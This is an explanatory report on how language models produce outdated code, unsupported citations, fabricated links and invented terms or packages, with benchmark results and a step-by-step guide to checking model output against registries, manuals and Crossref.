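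GPT-3.5 used the old function 85.7 percent of the time when the surrounding code came from a program that used the old function, and 17.8 percent of the time when it came from a program that used the new one. A newcomer who pastes code from an old tutorial and asks a model to extend it is therefore likely to get more code that uses outdated functions.

### Version-specific code in 2025 and 2026

GitChameleon 2.0 has 328 problems on 26 Python libraries. Each problem must be solved for a stated library version, released between 2014 and 2023. Most of the models had probably seen those versions in training, so the difficulty was distinguishing between them. The largest commercial models solved 48 to 51 percent of the problems.

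Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three libraries for numerical work and machine learning. The models had to fill in missing calls, name functions from descriptions and list their parameters. The researchers compared functions that had stayed the same with functions that maintainers had added, removed or altered. These are average scores out of 100 for six of the models:

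| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The top three models have training cutoffs later than every library version in the test, but they still did worse on changed functions, especially in the newest releases. Their scores on unchanged functions from the same releases stayed level. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that scores depend on how much code for a version had accumulated by the time of training. They didn't measure this directly, but the training cutoff alone wouldn't explain the pattern.

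The models rarely chose a function from the wrong version. They more often chose another real function, typically a familiar one that works in most versions. Parameters were a bigger problem. When GPT-5.5 listed the parameters of PyTorch functions that had changed, 6.3 percent of its answers belonged to a different version and 6.5 percent did not exist in any version the researchers tracked.

Versions in the middle of a library's history can be particularly difficult for language models. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tested models on versions 0.43, 1.3 and 2.0 of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. An API is the set of functions and other parts of a library that programs can use. GPT-5.4's code worked on the first try 55 percent of the time on average. Models whose training data probably included version 2.0 generally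 did better on that version, but a later training cutoff helped less with version 1.3, where old and new ways of writing code overlap.

These benchmarks don't include the best current models. The gap between unchanged and changed functions fell from 12 points for GPT-5.1 to 6 for GPT-5.5, so the gap may well be smaller now.

### How maintainers announce changes

Cipollone and colleagues tracked three libraries across versions and found that between 33 and 71 percent of the libraries' public functions and other items were added, removed or given different parameters.

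*Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) covers 830 cases from 33 libraries in which the maintainers had named a replacement for a deprecated call. About 69 percent of the old calls kept working for a while after the maintainers announced the deprecation. The rest apparently stopped working in the release that announced it, or earlier, so people who upgraded had no warning period. The study's counts imply that at least 606 of the 830 old calls, or about 73 percent, had stopped working by August 2025.

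Even a documented replacement can be hard to find. He and Xiao sampled the notes for 165 releases, and only 38 had a separate section on deprecations. The most common clues were words beginning with "deprecat" or "mov" and the word "instead", so it makes sense to search the notes for those.

He and Xiao left out cases without a named replacement, so their study doesn't measure how common those are. Mahmud, Che and Yang (2026) report in *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* that of 1,000 deprecated items in Android, Google's system for phones, 14 percent had no recommended replacement and 28 percent had more than one. In a separate sample of 300 that they checked by hand, 23 percent had none. A newcomer should be wary if a model offers a one-for-one substitute that the official documentation doesn't mention.

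### Correcting the model or its output

One remedy is to keep a list of deprecated functions and correct the model's code as it writes. Wang and colleagues' program, ReplaceAPI, swaps in the new name for each deprecated function it finds in a completion, then has the model rewrite the rest of the call. This fixed more than 85 percent of the deprecated calls from each of the six open models they tested.

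When a model replaces an outdated function name, it also has to rewrite the rest of the call, because the parameters may have changed too. In 2021, PyTorch's maintainers deprecated `torch.lstsq(B, A)`, which fits a line or surface to data, in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)`, which takes the two inputs in the opposite order. Wang and colleagues wrongly cite this pair as a change that left the parameters alone. If someone changes only the name, the code can run without an error and solve the wrong problem.

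*Model editing* adjusts some of a model's internal numbers to replace one piece of knowledge. Lin and colleagues tried ten editing methods on three small open models, using code where each model consistently chose a deprecated function. The best method, AdaLoRA, was good at teaching the models the replacement functions, but it also changed their answers about unrelated functions.

To limit this damage, Lin and colleagues measured how much each layer of the network mattered for each function. They edited only the layers specific to the target function and left alone those that mattered for every function, since these probably held general knowledge. This preserved unrelated answers 46 to 79 percent better, depending on the model, and the edits remained about as effective.

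*Unlearning* makes a model less likely to use the old function but doesn't specify a replacement. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* that this suits programming better, because a task often has several good solutions. In their example, a model completed the same code five times, using the deprecated `torch.norm` once, the official replacement once and other functions three times. An edit that pushes the model towards the official replacement could also make those other solutions less likely.

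Liu and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods, also on small open models. The best compromise was Gradient Difference, which trains the model away from examples of the old function while still training it on examples it should keep. Functions deprecated after the training cutoff were much harder to remove, presumably because the model had seen little besides the old form.

Neither technique is much use to the charity's employee, who can't edit a commercial chatbot. The experiments also don't show how well editing or unlearning would work on a model hundreds of times larger.

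### Stating the version

Telling the model which version of a library you have does little by itself. Cipollone and colleagues tested this on PyTorch functions that had changed. Adding the version to the prompt changed accuracy by −0.1 to 1.6 points for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models reasoned before answering, the gain was 1.7 to 2.8 points.

Even if a model has learned that version 2.1 exists, it may mix up that version's details with those of version 1.9. The version number is still worth including because a model or tool that looks things up needs it to find the right page.

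### Supplying documentation

Giving the model the documentation helps much more. Misra and colleagues searched 536 documentation pages for each problem and gave each model the three best matches. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 48.5 to 58.5 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 48.8 to 56.1 percent. The search found only about half of the relevant pages, so a better search might have helped more.

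In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the right page in the prompt so that the models didn't have to find it. They collected 270 library changes made after December 2023 and tested 11 models whose training data ended before then. Each model had to write a short example using the changed function.

When the models had only a brief description of the change, 75 percent of their answers made some use of it, and 43 percent of those ran. With the full documentation, 93 percent made some use of it, and 66 percent of those ran. The share of all answers that both used the change and ran therefore roughly doubled, from about 32 to 62 percent. Most of the models were small and all are now old, so the improvement is more informative than the rates.

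Cipollone and colleagues report a gain of 10 to 20 points from adding a description of the required function with its name removed. This is weaker evidence for supplying current documentation, because some of the gain probably came from a clearer request. Without the description, the model had to infer from unfinished code what the programmer wanted.

Several services now supply documentation automatically. Some websites publish an llms.txt file, a plain-text guide to their pages for language models. Context7 gives coding assistants the documentation for many libraries. Google's *Introducing the Developer Knowledge API and MCP Server* describes a similar service for Google's own products. (MCP is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools.) With Google's service, the assistant first searches for relevant passages and then fetches the full pages (InfoQ, 2026).

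Google indexed new and updated pages within a day during the public preview, according to Techzine's *Google gives AI tools access to developer documentation*. That should largely solve the cutoff problem for those products. No independent tests seem to have measured how much these three approaches improve a model's answers.

### When documentation doesn't help

The newest documentation is wrong for someone who has an older version installed. If the employee's computer has Splink 3 and a service gives the model the Splink 4 manual, the model will write code that fails.

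When documentation is brief, the model has to fill in the missing details without a source. For example, a release note may name a new function without listing its parameters. The descriptions in Ashik's experiment were similarly brief, and most of the answers that used the change didn't run.

A model can also rely on its training data instead of the documentation in the prompt. NumPy 2.0.0 added the function `unique_values`. Ashik and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the function's documentation and asked for an example, but the model called the older `unique` and named the result `unique_values`. Someone glancing at the code would see the new name and might assume the model had followed the instructions.

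Small changes to a function were the hardest for models to get right. With full documentation, 77 percent of answers ran when they replaced a deprecated function with its successor, compared with 58 percent when the function was still in the library but had changed in some detail, such as a parameter. Ashik and colleagues suggest that models revert to outdated usage more easily when the function is familiar.

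Sometimes a model doesn't search the web even when it can. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch problems, and it never used the tool. The instruction to output only the missing code may have discouraged searching. Even so, a newcomer who wants an answer based on the current manual should explicitly ask the model to consult it.

### Running the code

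An error message can show a model which library details it has wrong. Misra and colleagues ran each failed answer through a simple test, gave the model the resulting error and let it try again. This raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5 to 63.4 percent, a larger gain than it got from documentation. Some of these messages may have contained the answer, as the test's error message in the seaborn example named the correct parameters. Deprecation warnings in real libraries often do this too.

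Asking the model to check its own work helps less, but it doesn't require a test. Ashik and colleagues told their models to confirm that the old function was gone and that every parameter was real, and to rewrite the code if either check failed. They also told the models to reason first, which did little by itself. With both instructions, the share of answers that ran rose from 66 to about 74 percent, counting only answers that used the change.

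You can give the model a more specific hint by telling it what kind of change to expect. When Mahmud and colleagues added the type of change and the usual way of handling it to prompts for 156 Android updates, the number of correct updates rose from 139 to 147.

The employee can find the installed version of Splink with the command `pip show splink`, open the manual for that version and paste the relevant page into the conversation. It is safest to try the model's code on a short list of made-up donors first. Python hides some deprecation warnings by default, but running the program with `python -W default` shows them, and the employee can paste them into the conversation too.

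## What web search corrects and what it leaves

A chatbot that searches the web can name a package released last week and copy a manual's address instead of guessing it. Search also makes claims more reliable overall. In *HalluHard*'s tests, which required a source for every factual claim, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of about 60 percent without search and 30 percent with it. Many of the remaining errors involved real sources. For example, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrote that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

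When a model answers with search, errors can enter as it decides to search, writes queries, receives results, chooses which pages to cite and writes the text. Amani and colleagues studied all of these stages in ordinary use. They recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who requested their chat histories under European privacy law and donated them, a total of 171,264 conversations. The researchers also gave four recent models the same 1,000 opening messages from these users.

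### Deciding whether to search

The first possible error is to answer from memory when a search was needed. The four models made very different decisions:

| Model | Prompts it searched for | Accuracy with search | Accuracy without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58% | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 77% | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 3.29 | 3.41 |

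Another language model graded accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5. Each row covers only the prompts for which the model in that row chose to search. The researchers then repeated those prompts with search turned off. The scores therefore show how much search helped each model, but not which model was best.

Search made three of the models clearly more accurate. Claude's answers became more complete but slightly less accurate. That small drop may not mean much, because accuracy was hard to grade. Three people who rated 30 answers were usually within a point of one another, but by a stricter measure they agreed no more than chance would predict.

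All four models scored higher on the prompts they answered without searching. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search. But those prompts may have been easier, and the researchers didn't test whether searching would have improved the answers.

The 14 and 83 percent aren't everyday rates either, because ChatGPT had searched for half of the 1,000 prompts when users first sent them. In the donated conversations, some of which date from 2023, the chatbots searched in 3 to 6 percent of their replies. Claude searched least often in those conversations, although it searched the most in the test.

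Part of the variation in how often models search comes from the instructions that companies give them. OpenAI's o4-mini searched the web on 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those written for GPT-5.3-chat. But GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts with its own instructions and on only 169 with o4-mini's, so the model itself mattered more than the instructions.

On all four platforms, programming was among the topics that least often led to a search. Someone new to a technical field may therefore get an answer from the model's memory unless they ask for a search.

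### Queries and results

The model next has to turn the conversation into a query. Nearly 80 percent of the users' messages had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15 words. The charity's employee might explain that names are misspelled, addresses are old and the data can't leave the office. A ten-word query will leave out some of these details.

Most of the words in a first query came from the conversation, so if the employee has used a wrong term, the model will probably search for it. Later queries tended to add names, places and dates. This helps if the first results were on the right subject, but if they were mostly about one company's product, the search may narrow to that product.

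The chatbots also differed in how many pages they found and how many of those they cited:

| Chatbot | Queries per answer | Pages found per answer | Share of found pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 43 | 13% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 41 | 2% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 17 | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 14 | 34% |

The search results came disproportionately from a few websites. In the donated conversations, ten sites supplied 21 percent of ChatGPT's results and 32 percent of Grok's. When the researchers gave the same prompts to the newer models, ten sites supplied 48 percent of GPT-5.3-chat's results.

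Reddit and YouTube were prominent in ChatGPT's and Grok's results but absent from Claude's, where GitHub, Microsoft's documentation and the programming site Stack Overflow ranked highly. Some of this difference reflects what each chatbot's users asked about, but the mix of sites also differed when the prompts were identical.

Web search favours certain sites, so a small project's manual may never reach the model, even if it is the best source. Programmers can avoid this problem by using a service that gives the model the official documentation directly. The preference for certain sites also makes agreement between two chatbots less informative, because both may have read the same Reddit thread.

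The pages that models cited came from sites ranked higher on the Tranco list than those in the search results as a whole. Amani and colleagues describe these sites as more authoritative, but Tranco ranks websites by popularity, so a discussion site can easily rank above the organisation that publishes a standard.

### Fabricated links

Fabricated links are rare in answers that use web search. In the donated conversations, 1.9 percent of the links ChatGPT cited were fabricated, as were 1.7 percent of DeepSeek's, 1.2 percent of Claude's and 0.3 percent of Grok's. A link counted as fabricated if the page was missing and the Wayback Machine had no copy.

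Even these rates probably overstate how often the models invented an address. ChatGPT cited 3,277 links that counted as fabricated, but 3,190 of them were in its search results, so most were probably real pages that the archive had missed. That leaves 87 suspicious links out of 168,510 that ChatGPT had added itself.

These rates are well below those in an earlier study. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found rates of 3 to 13 percent on difficult research tasks. It tested systems from 2025 or earlier, one of which gave an average of 113 links per task. The chatbots in the newer study cited one to eight pages per answer, mostly for everyday questions.

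The studies also counted fabricated links differently. Rao and colleagues treated almost any error, including no reply, as a failed link. Amani and colleagues counted a link only if the server replied that the page doesn't exist or is gone. A link to an invented site name gives no reply, so it would count as fabricated in the first study and as "unknown" in the second. Between 8 and 10 percent of the links in the donated conversations were unknown, so some of these may be invented. Measuring how much of the gap comes from better systems would require applying both rules to the same links.

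### Claims that no page supports

A model can find good pages and still write something that isn't in them. Amani and colleagues split the answers into single claims and had a language model check each claim against the pages. The pages cited right after a claim supported it for 30 to 46 percent of claims. Other pages cited in the same answer supported many of the remaining claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, pages that the model had found but not cited supported another 14 to 53 percent of claims.

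At least 15 to 20 percent of claims had no support in any page the model found. Most of these presumably came from the model's memory, though some may have come from pages that the researchers' program couldn't read. Unsupported claims also scored lowest for accuracy, averaging 2.84 out of 5 on ChatGPT, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the nearest citation. On Grok the averages were 3.40 and 4.40. The difference was smaller on DeepSeek, and there were too few Claude answers to be sure there was a difference.

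A claim can be true even if the page linked beside it doesn't mention the claim. That is still a problem for newcomers, who can't tell whether the support is on another page or doesn't exist.

### How often citations fail to support the text

In *Verified Misguidance*, the largest recent test for unsupported citations, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models with search in March and April 2026. The questions covered subjects from medicine and law to programming. The researchers downloaded the cited pages where they could and had GPT-4o-mini compare 761,495 passages from the answers with the pages cited for them.

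In 30.6 percent of cases, the page didn't support the passage or the passage distorted it. In most of these, nothing on the page supported the passage. In milder cases, the model had dropped an important qualification or reversed the meaning. The failure rate was 12.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 42.3 percent for GPT-5 and 44.9 percent for the worst model.

Part of the gap between companies may come from how the researchers matched text to links. Anthropic's and Google's systems return the passage that belongs to each link. For the other three companies, the researchers took two sentences around each link. One of those sentences may have had nothing to do with the link, which would make those companies' models look worse.

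A low failure rate per link still produces many flawed answers when each answer has many links. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 63 percent of its answers had at least one that failed the test.

Seo and colleagues also judged whether each page was a suitable kind of source for its subject. A forum counts as a good source on programming, for example, but a poor one on medicine. Overall, 27.1 percent of citations went to unsuitable sources. The rate was 8.0 percent for GPT-5 and 30.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, even though Claude Haiku 4.5 represented its sources most faithfully.

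About 21 percent of all citations were to company websites, and this share hardly varied between models. This is another way vendors' own terms can end up in a newcomer's glossary, with a citation that makes them look established.

### Why more searching can make citations worse

Research reports have more unsupported citations than short answers do. When Onweller and colleagues checked reports by 11 commercial models, the cited pages supported between 39 and 77 percent of the claims. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links led to relevant pages, but those pages supported only 48 percent of its claims. The test was strict, because a link at the end of a passage had to support every earlier sentence in it that had no link of its own.

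The researchers also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. With a limit of two uses, about 80 percent of claims had support. With a limit of 150, the figure fell to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17 percent for GPT-5.4, though the links remained just as relevant. So a newcomer who asks for the most thorough search may get a longer report with less reliable citations.

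Combining many pages seems to cause a large share of the errors. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three research systems in which several models pass notes to one another. They compared what each model wrote with what it had received, and counted a sentence as a mistake if its content had no support or its citations were missing or incomplete.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8 percent of excerpts taken from a single document had mistakes. When the same part of the system summarised all the documents from a search, the rate was 62.0 percent. In another system, 0.9 percent of the sentences in summaries of single documents had mistakes.

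About 85 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the model that assembled the report. Roughly a third of that model's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. The researchers told the model not to use uncited notes and, in a separate change, gave it original excerpts instead of other models' notes. These changes raised the share of properly supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

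The study covered only 20 research tasks, and the automatic checker gave exactly the same verdict as people 76 percent of the time. But the difference between one document and many is too large for these limitations to explain. The employee can use this by having the model find a few good pages, then asking about them one at a time.

### When the web repeats a wrong term

Suppose the employee asks a chatbot to search for "surname discounting", a half-remembered name for what Splink's manual calls a term frequency adjustment. The search engine returns the closest pages it has, perhaps including that manual. The model then explains the technique correctly and links to the manual as its source for the name, although the manual never uses it. A newcomer who opens the page will recognise the idea and may not notice that the name is missing.

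The problem is worse if some page uses the invented term. People publish chatbot-written glossaries and articles, which can include invented terms. Few other pages contain such a term, so a search for it is likely to find these glossaries and articles. The model can then cite a page that supports its answer, even though the page's only source was another model. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens, but wrong terms have spread through published text in similar ways.

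Some published papers mention "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist. The real technique is scanning electron microscopy, a standard way of making detailed images of surfaces. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to two unrelated errors. When two papers from the 1950s were digitised, the software read across the columns and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in papers by Iranian scientists, probably through mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that used it.

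The phrase also got into language models. Snoswell and colleagues gave several models extracts from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training. The tests show that the models had learned the phrase, but not that they would suggest it to someone asking about microscopes. It also isn't known whether AI wrote any of the 22 papers.

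A newcomer who searched for the phrase would have found what looked like good evidence that it was a real term. Retraction Watch (2025), which reports on problems in published research, found that a Google search brought up a 1959 paper, where the words appear in neighbouring columns but not as a phrase. The publisher Elsevier also defended a 2024 paper's use of the phrase, saying the editor had accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

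Search can spread a new term much faster than training can. The first blog post about bixonimania, an eye condition invented by a Swedish researcher, appeared in March 2024. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. That is almost certainly too soon for the post to have entered the training data, so Copilot probably found it by searching.

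Corrections took much longer. The journal paper that had cited bixonimania stood until March 2026, when the journal's editor retracted it over three irrelevant references, including the one to the fictitious disease. The paper's authors disagreed with the decision, according to the retraction notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026).

Both terms have since had enough publicity that a search should also turn up articles explaining the mistake. An invented term in record linkage is unlikely to get that much attention, so the employee could find a page that uses it but no article correcting it.

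## Checking the results against authoritative sources

An overview that is mostly right can still be almost certain to contain errors. Suppose the charity's employee has 12 packages, 20 links and 10 papers, and the model gets 4 percent of packages, 5 percent of links and 30 percent of papers wrong. These rates are assumed but plausible. For example, the five models Churilov tested invented about 4 to 5 percent of the packages they mentioned.

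If each of *n* items independently has a chance *r* of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Kind of item | Number | Assumed error rate | Bad items expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 12 | 4% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Links | 20 | 5% | 1 | 64% |
| Papers | 10 | 30% | 3 | 97% |

The employee should expect four or five bad items among the 42. The chance that there are none at all is about 0.6 percent.

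The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong item doesn't make another more likely. In practice, errors often come in batches. Suppose the 20 links lead to five websites, four links to each, and the model gets all the links to a site either right or wrong. The chance of at least one bad link then falls from 64 to 23 percent, but the expected number of bad links is still one, because bad links now come in groups of four. An employee who finds one bad link should therefore check the other links to that site next.

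Checking a few items and trusting the rest doesn't work well. If three of the ten papers are bad, a random sample of three will miss all of them 29 percent of the time. Even when the employee finds a bad paper, they won't know which of the unchecked papers are bad.

### The order of checks

It's more efficient to check in this order:

1. Sort the items by what an error would cost.
2. Check that each item exists.
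3. Check that it is what the model says it is.
4. Check that it is current.
5. Look for what is missing.

The employee first checks the packages they plan to install, because a harmful one could read the donor list. They then check for errors that are hard to notice, such as a setting that makes the software merge the records of two different people called Smith without an error message. After that, they check the papers they plan to cite. Most dead links can wait, because the employee will notice them when they try to read the page.

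Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, also recommend matching the amount of checking to the risk. They think information used for regulations, safety and financial decisions needs careful checks of its source and whether it is up to date, while low-risk or creative tasks need less checking.

The employee first checks whether each item exists, because this is the quickest check and there's no point in reading up on a package that doesn't exist. The search for missing items comes last because it works much better with terms the employee has already confirmed.

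### Where to look

An *authoritative source* is the body or record that settles whether an item exists and what it is. No single source covers every kind of item, and each has gaps.

| Item | Where to look | What you can find out | What you still won't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | ISO's Online Browsing Platform, or IEC Electropedia for electrical terms | How a standards committee defines it | Whether people in your field use it |
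| Term | Texts by practitioners who don't work together | What people in the field mean by it | Whether a neighbouring field has another word |
| Package | PyPI or npm, plus the project's own site | Who published it, and when | Whether the code is safe |
| Library detail | Release notes, and the manual for your version | What changed, and in which version | Any changes the maintainers left out |
| Link | The maintainers' site | Where the page is now | Whether the model's address ever worked |
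| Paper | Crossref, then the publisher's page | Its title, authors, year and DOI | Whether it supports the claim, until you read it |
| Standard | The RFC Editor, or the catalogue of the body that issued it | Its number, title and status | The wording of a clause, if you have to buy the text |

Anyone can search the online platform of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for free. Kwiatek and Kodura explain that it covers terms, graphical symbols and codes, such as those for countries and currencies, and that visitors can read but not edit the entries. They also cite research showing that ISO standards often use terms inconsistently or leave them undefined. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a similar free dictionary called Electropedia.

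A definition on these sites may belong to a different field. ISO's vocabulary for paints, for example, defines "blocking" as two surfaces sticking together when at least one has a coating. The employee will learn more from a survey article such as Olivier Binette and Rebecca Steorts's 2022 "(Almost) All of Entity Resolution". If the article and Splink's manual use "blocking" in the same sense, the employee can be fairly confident about the term. A term missing from both may still be real, but a beginner probably doesn't need it.

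Most scholarly publishers register their DOIs through Crossref, and anyone can search its records. A paper that isn't there may still exist, especially if it is old or its publisher uses another service. Naser had a model with web search look for 75 references that a program had classed as hallucinated after checking Crossref and two other databases. Eight turned out to be real.

A paper is current mainly if nobody has retracted or corrected it. According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, language models can't identify retracted or corrected sources without extra tools. Publishers normally put a notice on the paper's page, and Crossref's records include many retractions, so the employee can look for these while confirming the authors.

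The RFC Editor's website has a page for each RFC, giving its title, its status and any later documents that update or replace it. Suppose a model calls RFC 4180 "the official standard for CSV files". The page confirms that the document exists and is about CSV files, but lists its status as "informational", so it isn't an official standard. The page also shows that RFC 7111 updated it in 2014.

### When an attacker owns the name

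Finding a package in a registry shows only that somebody published something under that name, and that person could be a slopsquatter. The project's website is a better place to start than the registry page, because anyone uploading a package can copy a real project's description and list its website as their own. The employee should find the project or its organisation independently, then check that the installation command on its website uses exactly the same package name.

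The date of a package's first release can also show that a model invented the name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) suggests comparing the packages a model recommends with a list of those that existed before the model's training cutoff. Suppose a model with a cutoff of June 2026 recommends a package from memory, and PyPI shows a first release in August. The model can't have learned about that package, so it must have invented the name. Either a developer later happened to choose the same name, or someone registered it to catch people who follow the model's advice.

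This test doesn't apply if the model found the package by searching, and it won't catch malicious packages older than the cutoff. Churilov also points out that PyPI shows only files that still exist, so a package can look newer than it is if its owner has deleted the early ones. A late date is therefore a reason to investigate before installing, but not proof of an attack.

Another useful check is to search for a package in OSV, a public database of malicious packages and other software security problems. Churilov used it to identify the 23 model-suggested names that had once hosted malware. OSV won't yet include very recent attacks.

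These checks can also go out of date. People later registered 24 of the invented names that Churilov had never published. Half of those registrations came within 89 days of the end of April 2026, when the models had just produced the names. A package that doesn't exist in May may exist in August, so the employee should check on the day they install it. They should also delete from their notes any names that fail the check, in case a colleague tries them later.

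### Several items, with times

Here are six items a model might give the employee. DonorMerge and DonorLink are imaginary, and the times are rough estimates for someone doing this for the first time.

| Item | Does it exist? | Is it what the model says? | Is it current? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The package Splink | Yes, on PyPI | Yes, its manual describes matching records that share no ID number | The package is, but the model's sample code is for version 3 | 5 minutes |
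| The package DonorMerge | Yes, on PyPI | Unclear, since it has no project site and its first release is later than the model's cutoff | Stop here and don't install it | 3 minutes |
| "A Theory for Record Linkage" by Fellegi and Holt | Yes, on Crossref | No, the second author is Sunter | Yes, there is no retraction notice | 3 minutes |
| A link to DonorLink's page on blocking | No, it leads to an error page | The manual's table of contents lists the page at another address | Yes, it is for the installed version | 3 minutes |
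| The term "surname discounting" | Not in the survey article or Splink's manual | The manual calls the technique "term frequency adjustment" | Yes, in the latest manual | 10 minutes |
| RFC 4180, "the official standard for CSV files" | Yes, at the RFC Editor | Only partly, because it is informational | RFC 7111 has updated it | 2 minutes |

Two of the six, the link and the term, fail the existence check. The page does exist, but at another address, and the technique exists under another name. Checking only for existence would have let DonorMerge, the wrong co-author and the outdated sample code through. The term takes longest to check because no registry covers it, so the employee has to read how other people describe the technique.

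Checking all 42 items would take a little over an hour and a half, at three minutes for each package, one for each link and four for each paper. People are reluctant to spend that long, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* notes that checking can use up the hours they save by using AI. It is much quicker to start with the items the employee plans to use. If those are two packages to install and three papers to cite, checking them takes 18 minutes, and the rest can wait until someone needs them.

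A program can do the existence checks much faster. Naser's program took a median of 1.2 seconds per reference, and at that speed 42 lookups would take under a minute. The employee could ask a coding agent to write one, as long as the program prints the registry's or database's reply for each item. But the employee still has to read the pages to check whether each item matches the model's description.

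### Looking for what is missing

The checks so far can't reveal a good tool that the model never mentioned. To find one, the employee needs a list that someone compiled without the model. For example, Jonathan de Bruin, the developer of the Python Record Linkage Toolkit, keeps a public list of free matching software. Survey articles can also help, as can project pages that compare a tool with its rivals.

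Comparing two lists also gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. If one list has *a* items, the other has *b* and they share *m*, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose the model's 12 packages and a human-made list of 20 have eight in common. The estimated total is 12 × 20 / 8 = 30. The two lists contain 24 different packages, so about six more may be on neither list. The real number is probably higher, because both lists are likely to favour well-known packages, which makes them overlap more than they would by chance.

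### Asking a second model

Asking a second model whether a term, tool or link exists is faster and less tedious than looking it up, but the second model's agreement is useful evidence only if models rarely agree about things that don't exist.

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 13 models from 2023 and 2024. The models wrote 8,840 multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects. One question asked which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which does not exist. The model that wrote each question also had to mark one of the four options as correct, although none was. Other models then tried to answer the questions with the options in a different order.

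The answering models picked the "correct" option 54 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. For half of the questions, the first model had written a paragraph about its made-up concept before writing the question. On those, the answering models picked the "correct" option 86 percent of the time, even though they never saw the paragraph.

Some of this agreement comes from clues in the questions. When the researchers answered 340 of them without help, they got 35 percent of the plain questions and 55 percent of the paragraph-based ones "right". In the paragraph-based questions, the chosen answer was often the longest. But the models did much better than the researchers, and simple strategies such as picking the longest answer didn't explain the difference.

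Google searches for over 90 percent of these concepts found nothing relevant, so the models probably hadn't read about them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models invent similar things because their training data overlap so much. Models from before ChatGPT learned from much less text, and most of them scored close to chance.

Every question in this experiment contained the made-up name. An employee who pastes one model's answer into another and asks for its opinion is doing much the same thing. It's better to give the second model only the original question. If the employee needs to ask about a particular name, asking directly whether it exists works best here too. Zhou and colleagues' models recognised made-up concepts better when asked directly than when "the concept does not exist" was a multiple-choice option.

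Agreement is better evidence when the models answer separately, at least for papers. In Naser's audit, titles that several models gave were much more likely to be real than titles from only one. That comparison probably exaggerates the value of agreement, because Naser counted each wording of a title separately. If a model slightly garbled a real title, the garbled version counted as a title from only one model. This may have happened often, since many of the "hallucinated" references were probably real papers with wrong details.

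Models from the same company are less useful as a check on each other. In Naser's audit, 54 percent of the titles that GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano gave came from both models. For most pairs of models, the figure was between 15 and 25 percent.

Two models are much more likely to invent the same package name than the same paper. Churilov compared the invented package names from each pair of models and found that, on average, both models had invented 22 percent of the pair's combined names. The overlap was 34 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, although different companies made them. All five models had 104 invented names in common. There seem to be no comparable figures for technical terms, but terms are usually short and made of common words, so their overlap is probably closer to that of package names than that of papers.

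A second model is therefore most useful for deciding what to check first. The employee can begin with the items that only one model listed, since these are more likely to be wrong. Some will be good but little-known, so the employee should look them up before deleting them. The employee still needs to check a package before installing it, even if both models listed it.

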